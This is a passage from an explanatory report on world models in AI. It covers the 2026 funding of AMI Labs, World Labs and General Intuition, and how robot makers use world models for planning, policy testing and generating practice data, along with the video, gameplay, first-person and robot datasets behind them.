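AMI raised its $1.03 billion in a seed round, the first stage of investment in a startup. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that the company was less than three months old and worth $3.5 billion before the investment. The investment brought its value to $4.53 billion, so the investors received about 23% of the company, assuming all their money bought new shares. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, a sceptical French report, pointed out that AMI had neither a product nor a research result of its own. The founders had planned to raise €500 million and raised almost twice that.

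In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, acknowledged that the company, which starts with fundamental research, will take longer than startups that have a product in three months, revenue in six and $10 million in annual recurring revenue within a year.

An investment like this can make sense even if the company will probably fail. Suppose AMI succeeds with probability p and is otherwise worthless. The investors break even on average if

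p × V = $4.53 billion

where V is the company's value if it succeeds. With a 10% chance of success, V has to be about $45 billion, and more once later investors take a share and the years of waiting count as a cost. Anyone who accepts LeCun's scientific argument could find that figure reasonable. But sales can't yet test it, so the decision depends on how much an investor trusts the argument and the people making it.

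Since March, AMI's visible output has been research. By about the start of November, French Tech Journal's running log of AMI news listed papers, hires, trademark filings and partnerships, but no product launch. The journal credits AMI with H-JEPA, a model that plans at several levels of abstraction, and with LpWorldModel, which is meant to make prediction easier by keeping most of the numbers in the latent at zero. An AMI researcher also helped create an open-source platform for building and testing world models.

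The company's results are sometimes hard to separate from LeCun's other work, because he is also a professor at New York University and publishes with former colleagues. *LeWorldModel*, a March paper on a small JEPA, is one example. The log also includes an "AMI Labs" robot planner with a 70% success rate at picking up and placing objects. This appears to be the planner that French Tech Journal (2026) credited in April to Meta, New York University, Brown University and Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

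The investment-research firm Sacra's profile *ami labs* describes how AMI plans to make money. Some businesses would pay for access to models that AMI hosts, while others would run a version, possibly open source, on their own computers. In October, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and its portfolio company Analog signed memoranda of understanding with AMI, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026). Such memoranda usually state an intention to work together without committing anyone to buy anything. An earlier partner, the medical software company Nabla, is a weak sign of outside demand because LeBrun co-founded it.

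AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) lists Toyota Ventures, Samsung and the Dassault family's industrial group among the company's investors. Companies like these could use world models in their own factories and products. They may therefore have invested partly to get an early look at the technology, which would make the investment worthwhile to them even if the financial return were poor.

### World Labs and AMD

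World Labs, by contrast, was selling a product before its billion-dollar funding round. In July 2026 it moved towards robotics by buying SceniX, a robotics company, for an undisclosed price. A week later it published a method for training robots in generated worlds. The idea is to copy a real place into simulation, train a policy there and then run it on a real robot.

On 28 September, the chip designer AMD agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in AMD shares. IT-Online's *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal by the end of 2026 if regulators approve it and the usual closing conditions are met. Li will then become AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president, reporting to its chief executive, Lisa Su. World Labs (2026) says Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall, two of its co-founders, will continue to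 lead the team with Li.

World Labs had raised $1.23 billion in total by February, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*, and AMD is paying between six and seven times that amount. The price is also about 60% above the $5 billion valuation that World Labs was reportedly discussing with investors in January.

However, AMD says it wants to know what computation future models will need so that it can design chips and systems for them, which has little to do with sales of 3D scenes. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* explains that AMD had already invested in World Labs in the February round and that World Labs had adapted its models to AMD's processors. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*, describes the deal as part of AMD's competition with NVIDIA. The price therefore indicates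 how much a chip company will pay for a leading research team, which may be far more than revenue from Marble's customers would justify.

### Who supplies the chips, models and data

NVIDIA profits from world models in more ways than any other company. It sells the chips that train and run them, offers Omniverse for conventional simulation and releases its Cosmos models openly. The free models help NVIDIA sell chips, because everyone who uses them needs processors. NVIDIA also invested in both AMI and World Labs. If the AMD deal closes, NVIDIA will presumably receive shares in AMD, its main rival.

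Google DeepMind develops its Genie models as part of Alphabet, so it doesn't need to raise money from outside investors. Alphabet also owns the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars record what their sensors detect and how the vehicle responds.

General Intuition's main asset is its access to recordings from Medal, a service where players upload clips of their games. It trains on billions of clips labelled with the players' actions. Its chief executive, Pim de Witte, argues that people play games and operate robots remotely in the same way, by looking at a screen and moving a controller. Dina (2026) reports in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* that the company turned down a $500 million bid from OpenAI for the data. General Intuition was seeking money at a valuation of $2 billion in June, and by September the valuation was $6.2 billion.

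### Data that nobody can download

The economic argument for these valuations starts with how companies obtain data. Developers can collect text and video from the web, so a competitor can usually build a similar collection. But to get records of actions and their results, somebody has to operate a machine and log every command along with what the sensors detected.

A robot that works 8 hours a day for 250 days produces 2,000 hours of recordings a year. To match the 44,000 hours of human video used to train NVIDIA's DreamDojo, a company would need 22 such robots for a year, plus people to steer or supervise them. Medal is on track to receive 3 billion clips a year. If the average clip lasts 30 seconds, that is 25 million hours, the amount 12,500 of these robots would record in a year.

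Zhang and colleagues argue that the advantage could last because a company with many vehicles or robots in use collects more data, which helps it improve its models and sell more machines, which then collect more data. Startups, universities and public agencies can't buy or copy that data.

The advantage may not be so secure, because a model may not need many labelled actions, as Hafner and colleagues found in Minecraft. If the same is true for robots, a small company could combine free video with a modest set of its own recordings, although each new robot design might need new data.

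A large dataset can contain the wrong actions. A game controller records which way a player pushed a stick, which is useful for steering a drone or a wheeled robot, but it doesn't record how hard to squeeze a full cup. General Intuition says it has far more action data than the leading robotics and world models use, but a robot hand may learn much less from an hour of game play than from an hour of handling real objects.

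Concentration could also be a problem for governments. A city buying a self-driving shuttle needs to know how it behaves in rare and dangerous situations, many of which can often be tested practically only in simulation. The shuttle's manufacturer may own the most useful simulator, because a good one depends on private details of the shuttle's sensors and known faults. Zhang and colleagues warn that the city would then depend on the same company to build the shuttle and to show that it is safe.

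A brief published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) proposes that the US government fund public simulation environments and public datasets of robot movements and of people operating robots remotely. The National AI Research Resource, a programme led by the National Science Foundation, would make these a specific goal. Other federal agencies would provide test sites for their own fields, and states would support real-world testing through their purchasing. According to the brief, some firms already share data and simulation tools, but the market is likely to provide too little for uses such as disaster response, where the benefits are spread widely and nobody has much reason to pay.

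Li co-wrote the brief, which makes clear that startups such as World Labs would be among those to benefit from public data. But the case for public data doesn't depend on who makes it. A shared dataset would help most with research and independent testing. It would do less to help competitors catch up with a company whose vehicles add new recordings every day.

### Reasons for doubt

It is hard to know what investors in world models are funding. LeBrun predicted in March that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding." By June, LeCun was calling the term a buzzword and Li was calling it overloaded, according to ABC News. French Tech Journal describes General Intuition as a world-model startup, although the models the company advertises are policies. Any total for investment in world models therefore depends heavily on which companies it includes.

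The year's largest deals also don't show a clear link between a company's price and what it had on sale.

| 2026 | Company | Deal | Valuation | Available to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | World Labs | Raised $1 billion | Not disclosed | Marble and its API |
| March | AMI Labs | Raised $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before the investment | Nothing |
| September | General Intuition | Raised $220 million | $6.2 billion | Waitlist for early access |
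| September | World Labs | Agreed sale to AMD | About $8.2 billion | Marble and its API |

Neither AMI's launch announcement nor World Labs' statement about AMD gives sales figures. This is normal for private companies, and AMI had said not to expect early revenue. But without sales figures, outsiders can't tell whether Marble has a few enthusiastic users or a growing business. A rising valuation doesn't show which, because it records what the latest investors agreed to pay.

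Estimates of the future market often come from companies that would profit from it. At the CES trade show in January 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that physical AI would transform the $50 trillion manufacturing and logistics industries. That is the size of the customers' industries, not the amount they would spend on world models. If they spent 0.1% of it, the market would be worth $50 billion a year, and at 0.01% it would be worth $5 billion. AMI's investors could do very well in the first case and badly in the second, and the $50 trillion figure doesn't show which is more likely.

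## What robot makers use world models for

Robot makers are interested in world models mainly because recordings of robots at work are scarce. Videos of the changing world are abundant, as Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *OpenWAM* (2026), but few recordings include the commands a robot would have to carry out. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then taught it about actions using under 62 hours of robot recordings. Those hours came from DROID, a public collection of 95,599 recordings of one type of robot arm, according to *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

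Text is even more plentiful. Reading aloud the 10 trillion tokens in LeCun's early estimate for a language model would take about 830 million hours at 150 words a minute.

| Training data | Hours |
|---|---|
| Text for a language model, read aloud | About 830 million |
| Video for an early Cosmos model | 20 million |
| Video for V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million |
| First-person human video and robot recordings for OpenWAM | About 6,400 |
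| Robot recordings for V-JEPA 2's action training | Under 62 |

An hour of robot recordings is more useful for training a robot than an hour of YouTube, but probably not thousands of times more useful. Robot makers are also short of testing time. Each trial occupies a robot, and someone has to put the objects back and deal with failures, as World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) explains. Properly measuring a policy's performance across many tasks can take hundreds of thousands of trials, according to Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025).

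Developers use world models to plan a robot's movements, to test policies, to generate practice, and as the basis of the policy itself.

### Planning towards a picture of the goal

To tell V-JEPA 2-AC what to do, Assran and colleagues gave it a photograph of the result they wanted, such as a cup in its new place. The encoder turns the photograph into features z_g and the current camera image into features z. For each candidate sequence of actions a, the model predicts the features that would follow, and the planner scores them by their distance from the goal:

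score(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here P is the predictor, s is the current position of the robot's hand, and a lower score is better. Suppose there were only two features and the goal was (4, 1). A movement predicted to lead to (3, 1) would score 1, and one predicted to lead to (1, 0) would score 4, so the robot would choose the first.

The planner doesn't try every possible movement. It searches in rounds:

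1. It draws 800 candidate movements at random from a bell curve centred on no movement.
2. It scores them all and keeps the best few.
3. It fits a new bell curve to those few and draws again.

After ten rounds, the robot makes the movement at the centre of the last curve, takes a new picture and starts again. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because the robot recordings contain few large ones.

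Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that can also work from a goal image. Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million robot trajectories, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on all of DROID. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory.

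| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did much better than Octo at grasping objects and at picking them up and placing them, but the two did almost equally well at moving a box already in the gripper. Oddly, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at picking up and placing each object than at only grasping it, so the task set-up or chance must have had a large effect.

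For picking and placing, the robot also had help from three photographs showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final scene. It worked towards them in turn for 4, 10 and 4 steps. Planning each step took 16 seconds, so the robot spent almost five minutes planning how to move one cup. The researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image alone which way the arm will move.

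A planner can save time by starting from good suggestions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposes eight courses of action and a world model picks one, which helps only if at least one of the eight is good. Across 16 tasks, this method raised the success rate from 65% to 77%. On new variants of familiar objects, the rate rose from 25% to 49%, but it stayed near zero with new kinds of object or motion.

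### Testing policies in generated video

Google DeepMind's study used Veo 2, a text-to-video model, to test the policies that control robots. The team trained it further on robot recordings to generate the video that should follow from a camera image and a planned series of arm positions. A test starts with real images from the robot's four cameras. The policy chooses its next movements, Veo generates what the cameras would see, and the policy responds to those images. After eight seconds of video, a person decides whether the robot succeeded.

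The team compared eight versions of a VLA from the Gemini Robotics family on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including some instructions with typos and some in Spanish. The team checked the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, including those from later experiments. In ordinary scenes, Veo ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

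The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would reduce its success rate the least and the unfamiliar objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, but it was calculated from only a handful of conditions. When Veo ranked two conditions in the wrong order, their real success rates were usually close. The gap for the worst such mistake averaged 6 percentage points.

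The videos also helped explain failures. In one, the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, but the policy reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

The same method can expose dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one simulation, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. These individual examples don't show how many dangers Veo would miss or how many of its warnings would be false.

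Veo still had trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching another object.

Other world models also misjudge success rates, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. When Guo and colleagues tested three VLAs in Ctrl-World, a model based on an open video generator, it reproduced how well each followed instructions but underestimated how often they completed the task. One reason is that real robots often try again after a failed grasp, which Ctrl-World didn't always capture. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Ctrl-World with a conventional simulator and found that Ctrl-World overestimated success rates, as did NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5, possibly because both models had learned too closely from successful attempts. Developers can use such tests to choose between two policies, but not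 to predict reliably how often a robot will succeed.

### Practising in generated worlds

Guo and colleagues also used Ctrl-World to improve a policy. The model predicts, one second at a time, the views from two cameras beside the robot and one on its wrist, and its predictions stay coherent for more than 20 seconds. The wrist view matters because the side views often don't show the moment of contact. Versions that predicted only a side view showed a towel staying still when the real arm had moved it.

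The policy was π0.5, a leading VLA, and the tasks involved unfamiliar objects and instructions. A policy tends to do the same thing every time it faces the same scene, so the researchers had to provoke some variety:

1. They had a language model reword the instruction, or they started the arm from a different position.
2. They let the policy act inside Ctrl-World, generating 400 attempts per task.
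3. People watched the videos and kept 25 to 50 successful attempts.
4. The policy then trained on those attempts.

The policy's success rate on the real robot rose from 38.7% to 83.4% without any new real-world demonstrations. The policy could already pick things up, and practice taught it which object an unfamiliar instruction referred to. Guo and colleagues don't expect Ctrl-World to be accurate enough to improve the policy's grasp, because it models collisions, sliding and rotation imprecisely.

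World Labs uses a different method, which it calls real-to-sim-to-real. In July 2026, it described how it records a robot, its surroundings and demonstrations of a task, and rebuilds them as an interactive simulation. To check the simulation, engineers run the same sequence of movements there and on the real robot, and compare the results. They then produce thousands of variations by changing conditions such as lighting, clutter, friction and camera position. A policy trains in these variations before it controls the real robot. Unlike Ctrl-World, the system combines generated scenes with robot simulation, and it can give the policy exact data on contacts and forces during training.

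World Labs correctly says that its policies used no real-world training data, but the simulations depend on recordings of the real task, so someone still has to record each new task first. In five demonstrations, robots worked for an hour without human help. They routed and plugged in cables, moved a power cord around a refrigerator, transferred test tubes, and picked single markers and pencils out of a pile. An hour of work is much better evidence than a short clip, although World Labs chose the tasks and is selling the technology.

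It also tested whether the simulation could predict real results for a robot passing a cube from one hand to the other. Each version of the policy made 2,000 attempts in simulation and 100 on the robot, half of them with the cube in positions outside the range used for training. World Labs reports that policies that did better in simulation also did better on the robot. There were too few real trials to confirm any but fairly large differences between policies. In 50 attempts, a policy with a true success rate of 50% will typically score between 43% and 57%.

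### Policies built on video models

A world model can also become the policy, the part of the system that chooses the robot's actions. A world-action model (WAM) builds on a video generator, whereas a vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a model trained on images and text. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a VLA learns about physics only from robot actions, while a WAM's video model has learned how scenes change but not how to reason about language.

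*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, shows that a video generator needs little change to control a robot. The base model, Cosmos-Predict2, normally removes noise from a sequence of compressed video frames. *Cosmos Policy* adds "frames" that contain numbers instead of pictures: the robot's joint positions, its next actions, and its estimated chance of success. The network removes noise from the whole sequence, and the robot carries out the resulting actions.

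On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.5% of trials, compared with 97.4% for the best vision-language-action model (VLA). On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, it succeeded in 67.1% of trials after training on 50 demonstrations of each task, while the next best systems reached 66.4% after training on 300.

The researchers also compared Cosmos Policy with VLAs on a real two-armed robot, with 101 trials per method. The four tasks were putting objects on a plate, folding a shirt, collecting sweets in a bowl and putting sweets in a zip-lock bag. All the policies learned from the same demonstrations, as few as 15 for the shirt. Cosmos Policy had the best average score, 93.6 out of 100, and came first in three of the four tasks. One VLA often reached between two sweets instead of towards either, probably because it had learned to predict an average of the possible movements.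 A version of Cosmos Policy without video pretraining, which started with random weights, scored 18.7 points lower at folding shirts, and its movements were so jerky that the researchers stopped testing it for fear of damaging the robot.

Cosmos Policy can also plan by proposing several actions, predicting the result of each and choosing the most promising. Planning raised its score by 12.5 points on the two tasks with sweets when they started from difficult positions. It first needed 648 recordings of policies running, including failures, because a model trained only on successful demonstrations may not predict that the bag will slip from the gripper. Planning takes about five seconds for every two seconds of movement, which is too slow for tasks such as catching a falling cup.

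### Are they better than language-based policies?

Cosmos Policy and its rivals had different training histories, so their scores can't show whether video is a better starting point than language. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained a VLA and a WAM on the same first-person human videos and robot recordings for the same number of steps, then trained both further on simulated household tasks. The WAM succeeded in 45.4% of 240 trials and the VLA in 43.8%, a difference of four trials. That small lead may have come from model size, because the WAM's video model had 14 billion parameters and the VLA's language model had 4 billion.

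Both policies improved by five to six percentage points as the researchers increased the human video from 1% of their collection to all of it. The extra video made predictions of wrist movements more accurate, but it did not consistently improve predictions of finger movements. Human hands differ from robot hands, and exact finger positions are hard to work out from video.

Results on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, camera angle, objects and other features of familiar tasks, don't favour either family. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists overall scores of 53.6%, 71.4% and 85.7% for three VLAs and 69.5% for a WAM called LingBot-VA. The WAM scored close to the middle VLA, and the gaps between the VLAs were much larger. Although WAMs are supposedly weak with language, LingBot-VA scored slightly higher than all three VLAs when the instructions changed. It did far worse when the background changed.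 These scores come from separate papers, so they are less reliable than Yuan and colleagues' comparison.

Success rates may not reflect some differences in behaviour. In the simulations in *Beyond Task Success* (2026), WAMs often made more progress towards the right object and disturbed other objects less. The evidence is a correlation, so it doesn't show that predicting the future caused the better behaviour.

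Researchers also disagree about whether a WAM needs to predict future images while the robot is working. *Fast-WAM* (2026) describes a policy that learns from video prediction during training but skips it afterwards, so it can run in real time. It performed about as well as versions that predicted the future first, while removing video from its training hurt performance much more. If this holds generally, a WAM's main advantage comes from what it learns from video during training, and it doesn't need to predict future images while the robot is working.

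*iWAM* (2026) disputes this. Under familiar conditions, Fast-WAM matched a version that generates the future first, but it fell well behind on unseen tasks and in unseen environments. In *OpenWAM*, Wang and colleagues also got the best results when the model removed noise from future images and actions together as the robot worked. Researchers may therefore disagree because they test under different conditions. Skipping the prediction reduces performance only a little when the robot has practised the task, and more when it hasn't.

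### What language still does

Nearly all these systems still use language. Cosmos Policy receives its instructions through a text encoder. Ctrl-World relied on a language model to reword instructions for practice. Google DeepMind used Gemini models to caption Veo's training videos and to filter the scenes for its safety tests. The policies it tested were vision-language-action models (VLAs).

Yuan and colleagues compared detailed captions with two-word ones, a verb and an object, for the same recordings. Both the VLA and the WAM predicted wrist movements more accurately with the detailed captions. A detailed caption can specify which cup the person picked up and where it went, which helps a model connect an instruction with a movement.

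V-JEPA 2-AC is the exception because its goals are given as photographs, which is inconvenient outside a laboratory. Someone who wants the table cleared would have to supply a picture of the cleared table. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting such models to a language model so that people can state goals in words.

Some developers combine two kinds of policy, world action models (WAMs) and vision-language-action models (VLAs). *World Pilot* (2026) feeds a WAM's predictions of how the scene will change and how the robot will move into a VLA that follows the instructions.

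### Do good-looking predictions help robots?

Shang and colleagues tested 14 video and world models on tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. They combined 16 measures of video quality into one score, which had a correlation of 0.825 with people's ratings, 0.600 with the value of a model's videos as training data, and 0.360 with the model's success at planning actions. A correlation of 0.360 means that video quality accounted for only about 13% of the variation in planning success. The team ran the practical tests on only six models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

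The practical tests used two tasks, adjusting a bottle and ringing a bell. In the first test, π0.5 trained on 25 attempts generated by each model. In the second, the model predicted what should happen and a separate network worked out the actions. The last row gives the results for π0.5 trained on real data from the simulator.

| Model | Bottle, as training data | Bell, as training data | Bottle, as planner | Bell, as planner |
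|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 45% | 71% | 20% | 21% |
| RoboMaster | 7% | 68% | 8% | 20% |
| Vidar | 13% | 53% | 2% | 19% |
| Wan 2.2 | 15% | 41% | 12% | 20% |
| TesserAct | 1% | 35% | 1% | 35% |
| Genie Envisioner | 7% | 21% | 10% | 20% |
| π0.5 with real data | 77% | 66% | 77% | 66% |

Generated data from two models did slightly better than real data for the bell, but no model's data came close to real data for the bottle. All six models did far worse than the VLA as planners. These results don't contradict Cosmos Policy's, because that model learned to output actions itself, while these planners relied on a separate network to turn predictions into movements.

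A world model can produce good-looking video but get the robot's movements wrong. Google's Veo 3.1 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6 scored about 0.66 and 0.68 for image quality, compared with 0.35 for Ctrl-World. For how closely the generated arm followed the correct path, Ctrl-World scored 0.48 and the other two only 0.12. The comparison is a little unfair to the commercial models, because Shang and colleagues could train only the open models on the robot data. Still, the results give robot makers a good reason not to choose a world model by watching its videos.

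### Beyond short laboratory tasks

Most of these experiments involve one short job on a table. Google DeepMind's tests lasted eight seconds and Ctrl-World's lasted about 20. V-JEPA 2-AC needed photographs of the intermediate steps to move one object. World Labs' robots ran for an hour, but they repeated the same kind of short job.

Longer jobs are harder because each step is another chance to fail. If clearing a kitchen table takes ten movements, each succeeds 95% of the time, and the robot can't recover from a mistake, it will finish the job in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰). If each movement succeeded 67% of the time, the rate Cosmos Policy achieved in the simulated kitchen, the robot would finish in about 2% of attempts. Real robots can often try again after a missed grasp, but not after dropping a glass.

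Tasks that depend on touch are another weak point. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave three video-based world models a simulated sense of touch and compared them with ACT, a policy that doesn't use a world model. With Wan 2.2, one of these models, the robot plugged in an HDMI cable in every trial, compared with 20% of trials with ACT. But the robot lifted a bottle in 80% of trials with ACT and in none with any of the world models. Genie Envisioner predicted touch signals more accurately than Vidar on one measure, yet it never plugged in the cable, while Vidar did so in 70% of trials.

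Jin and colleagues also added touch sensors to a real robot controlled by Fast-WAM. Its average success rate at grasping a chip and wiping a table rose from 17.5% to 37.5%.

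## What the training videos and simulated spaces record

The touch sensors that more than doubled the success rate of Jin and colleagues' real robot measured something that almost no training video contains. A world model can lack information for four reasons, and each has a different remedy:

- *Never sensed.* A head-mounted camera films a worker's fingers closing on a part, but not how hard they press. Only another sensor could have measured that.
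- *Sensed but rare.* Web video shows comparatively few robots and warehouses, according to *Cosmos 3*, so NVIDIA added computer-generated scenes of both.
- *Discarded in encoding.* A camera may capture the small print on a bottle, only for the tokeniser to blur it.
- *Present without a label.* Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, shows hands lifting cups, but *Zeva-Ego* (2026) points out that it has no record of the hands' paths. Researchers have to estimate these from the pictures.

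Developers also filter their recordings, which can make a common sight rare or remove it altogether.

### Web video

NVIDIA gathered the 20 million hours of raw video for its first Cosmos models from proprietary collections and the public internet. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* gives these shares for the training set:

| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Nature | 20% |
| Hand motion and handling objects | 16% |
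| Spatial awareness and navigation | 16% |
| Driving | 11% |
| Human motion and activity | 10% |
| First-person views | 8% |
| Moving-camera shots | 8% |
| Computer-generated | 4% |
| Other | 7% |

NVIDIA considered nature footage less important and cut back on it, so the models may have seen less of it than the table suggests.

The company split the videos wherever the scene changed and discarded clips shorter than two seconds. It removed static shots, shaky shots, animation, game footage and clips with a lot of added text. It then dropped the 15% of clips with the worst blur, noise or lighting, and about 30% of the remaining data as duplicates. These filters make sense for a video generator, but a household robot will spend much of its time looking at rooms where nothing moves, some of them dim.

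For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA reduced 3 billion source videos to 347.7 million clips. It filtered less strictly this time, keeping clips with motion blur in the first stage of training, but it still rejected static ones. Widescreen video makes up 97.3% of the clips, so they include very little of what people film with a phone held upright.

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on public datasets and published how often they drew on each.

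| Source | Content | Hours | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| YT-Temporal-1B | General YouTube videos | 1.6 million | 18.8% |
| HowTo100M | YouTube tutorials | 134,000 | 31.8% |
| Kinetics | Human actions | 614 | 18.8% |
| Something-Something v2 | First-person clips of hands and objects | 168 | 5.6% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | None | 25.0% |

General YouTube videos account for 92% of the hours but less than a fifth of the samples. Tutorials make up almost a third of the samples. Another quarter are photographs repeated for 16 frames, so nothing in them moves.

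Assran and colleagues reduced the number of cartoons and clip art in the general YouTube videos by picking scenes that resembled four existing research datasets of human actions. In a comparison using only YouTube video, this selection raised average accuracy by 1.4 points across six tests. However, three of the four datasets also supplied tests, so part of the gain may have come simply from the selected scenes looking like the test material.

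### Gameplay

A computer running a game can log every button press along with the picture, which would solve the labelling problem, but most gameplay videos on the web come without this log. To train Genie, Bruce and colleagues searched for video titles about two-dimensional platform games, together with words such as "speedrun" or "playthrough". They collected 55 million clips of 16 seconds each, or 244,000 hours.

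Many of the clips showed menus or the faces of people streaming their games. The team spent about ten hours rating 10,000 clips by hand, trained a classifier on the best and worst of them, and used it to cut the collection to 30,000 hours. A model trained on this small part scored better on a measure of video quality than one trained on everything (54.8 compared with 61.4, where lower is better).

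Later collections recover the players' actions from the video. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing policy trained on videos in which the player had added a picture of a controller that lights up as they press buttons. Software reads the controller in each frame, with 96% accuracy for the buttons and somewhat less reliably for the joysticks. The videos came from 818 people and cover more than 1,000 games, but action role-playing games account for 35% of the hours.

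Magne and colleagues found that a model trained on all 71,000 hours too often took no action, so they kept only segments in which the player was pressing something at least half the time. This left 40,000 hours. A world model trained on the same selection would get less footage of what happens when the player does nothing.

Other developers record the actions directly. The dataset in *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) has 5,000 hours of play by 100 experienced players across 21 games, with every key press and mouse movement. *EgoCS-400K* (2026) describes 10,000 hours of the shooting game Counter-Strike, rebuilt from replay files of professional matches. These files also contain positions and events, so the dataset includes the game's state as well as the picture. But all the matches are on 13 maps, an average of about 770 hours per map.

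*RIGen* (2026) compares 11 gameplay datasets, of which only three include the game's state and only two include sound. Even a complete log of a game covers only what the programmers simulated. If every cup in a game weighs the same, a model can't learn from that game that full cups are heavier.

### First-person video

For *Ego4D* (2021), 14 research teams recruited 931 people to wear cameras for between one and ten hours at a time, and collected 3,670 hours of mostly unscripted daily life. The paper reports several biases in the footage. Most participants lived in cities or college towns, and the pandemic led to a lot of cooking, cleaning and crafts at home. Because a camera battery doesn't last all day, people tended to record the more active parts of their day.

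Ego4D's successors are larger and concentrate on work. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) lists two from the company Build AI: Egocentric-10K, with 10,000 hours of factory work, and Egocentric-100K, with 100,405 hours of manual labour. The larger one has a resolution of only 456 × 256 pixels.

The first release of HubEgo-100K has 10,124 hours of video. Its 12,227 contributors filmed their own jobs with phones strapped to their heads, and 83% of the footage comes from workplaces. The median contributor recorded 21 minutes, whereas Ego4D's participants averaged almost four hours.

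Deng and Zhou (2026) report in *HumanNet* that they collected a million hours of video by searching the web for human activity and adding existing datasets and their own recordings. According to *HumanScale* (2026), more than 800,000 of those hours are first-person.

Most of these developers want footage of hands at work. Amirian and colleagues kept only segments in which the wearer's hands were performing the named task, and a hand appears in about 95% of the frames they sampled. Deng and Zhou left out footage in which human movement was incidental.

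*Ego Guidance* (Amirian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this approach. It reports that adding raw Ego4D video to a robot policy's training made the policy slightly worse than training on robot data alone, while adding only steady clips with visible hands, a quarter of the total, made it slightly better. The differences were only one or two percentage points. Such filters also leave the model with less footage of what objects do when nobody is touching them, such as a pan boiling over while the cook looks for a towel.

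Researchers have to estimate the missing action labels. Deng and Zhou use software to reconstruct hand and body positions from the video and transfer them to a humanoid skeleton. They call a clip "robot-ready" if the transfer error is below 15 millimetres and more than 60% of the frames are usable. An error near 15 millimetres wouldn't matter much when reaching for a cup but would be too large for plugging in a cable.

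### Robot demonstrations

*HumanScale* puts the total length of all public robot recordings at about 20,000 hours, a fiftieth of HumanNet. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known public collection, pools recordings from 22 types of robot, but its contents are less varied than that number suggests. *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence* (2025) describes many of its datasets, including one with toy kitchens, another with a stylised kitchen and several in which a robot arm moves objects around on a table.

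DROID was an attempt to record robots outside the laboratory. Over 12 months, 50 people in North America, Asia and Europe recorded 350 hours in 564 scenes. AgiBot World uses a humanoid robot instead of an arm, and its developers staged the five settings it works in. These settings are a home, shop, factory, restaurant and office, and *OSCAR* (2026) lists 217 tasks across them.

One source can dominate even a large mixture. Cosmos 3 learned from about 5,400 hours of open robot data, more than four-fifths of it from AgiBot. The other five robot types, including the arm used for DROID, contributed less than 1,000 hours combined.

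Developers also differ on whether to keep recordings of failed attempts. *Ego Guidance* used only successful DROID recordings with movement and valid labels, which left 230 hours. Assran and colleagues dropped recordings shorter than four seconds but ignored whether the robot had succeeded. NVIDIA deliberately included failed attempts for Cosmos 3.

### Scanned and generated homes

Robots that learn to navigate buildings often practise in scans of real ones. Habitat-Matterport 3D, released in 2021 by researchers at Facebook and the scanning company Matterport, contains scans of 1,000 buildings, most of them homes. On average, each has about 112 square metres of floor that a robot could cross. That is a lot of clear floor for a home, and many people scan property to sell or let it, so the collection probably includes too many large, tidy homes and too few cramped ones.

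A scan of this kind is also a single rigid surface, so nothing in it can move separately. The robot can drive up to a kitchen cupboard but can't open it, and it can't pick up the cup on the table because the cup and table are one object.

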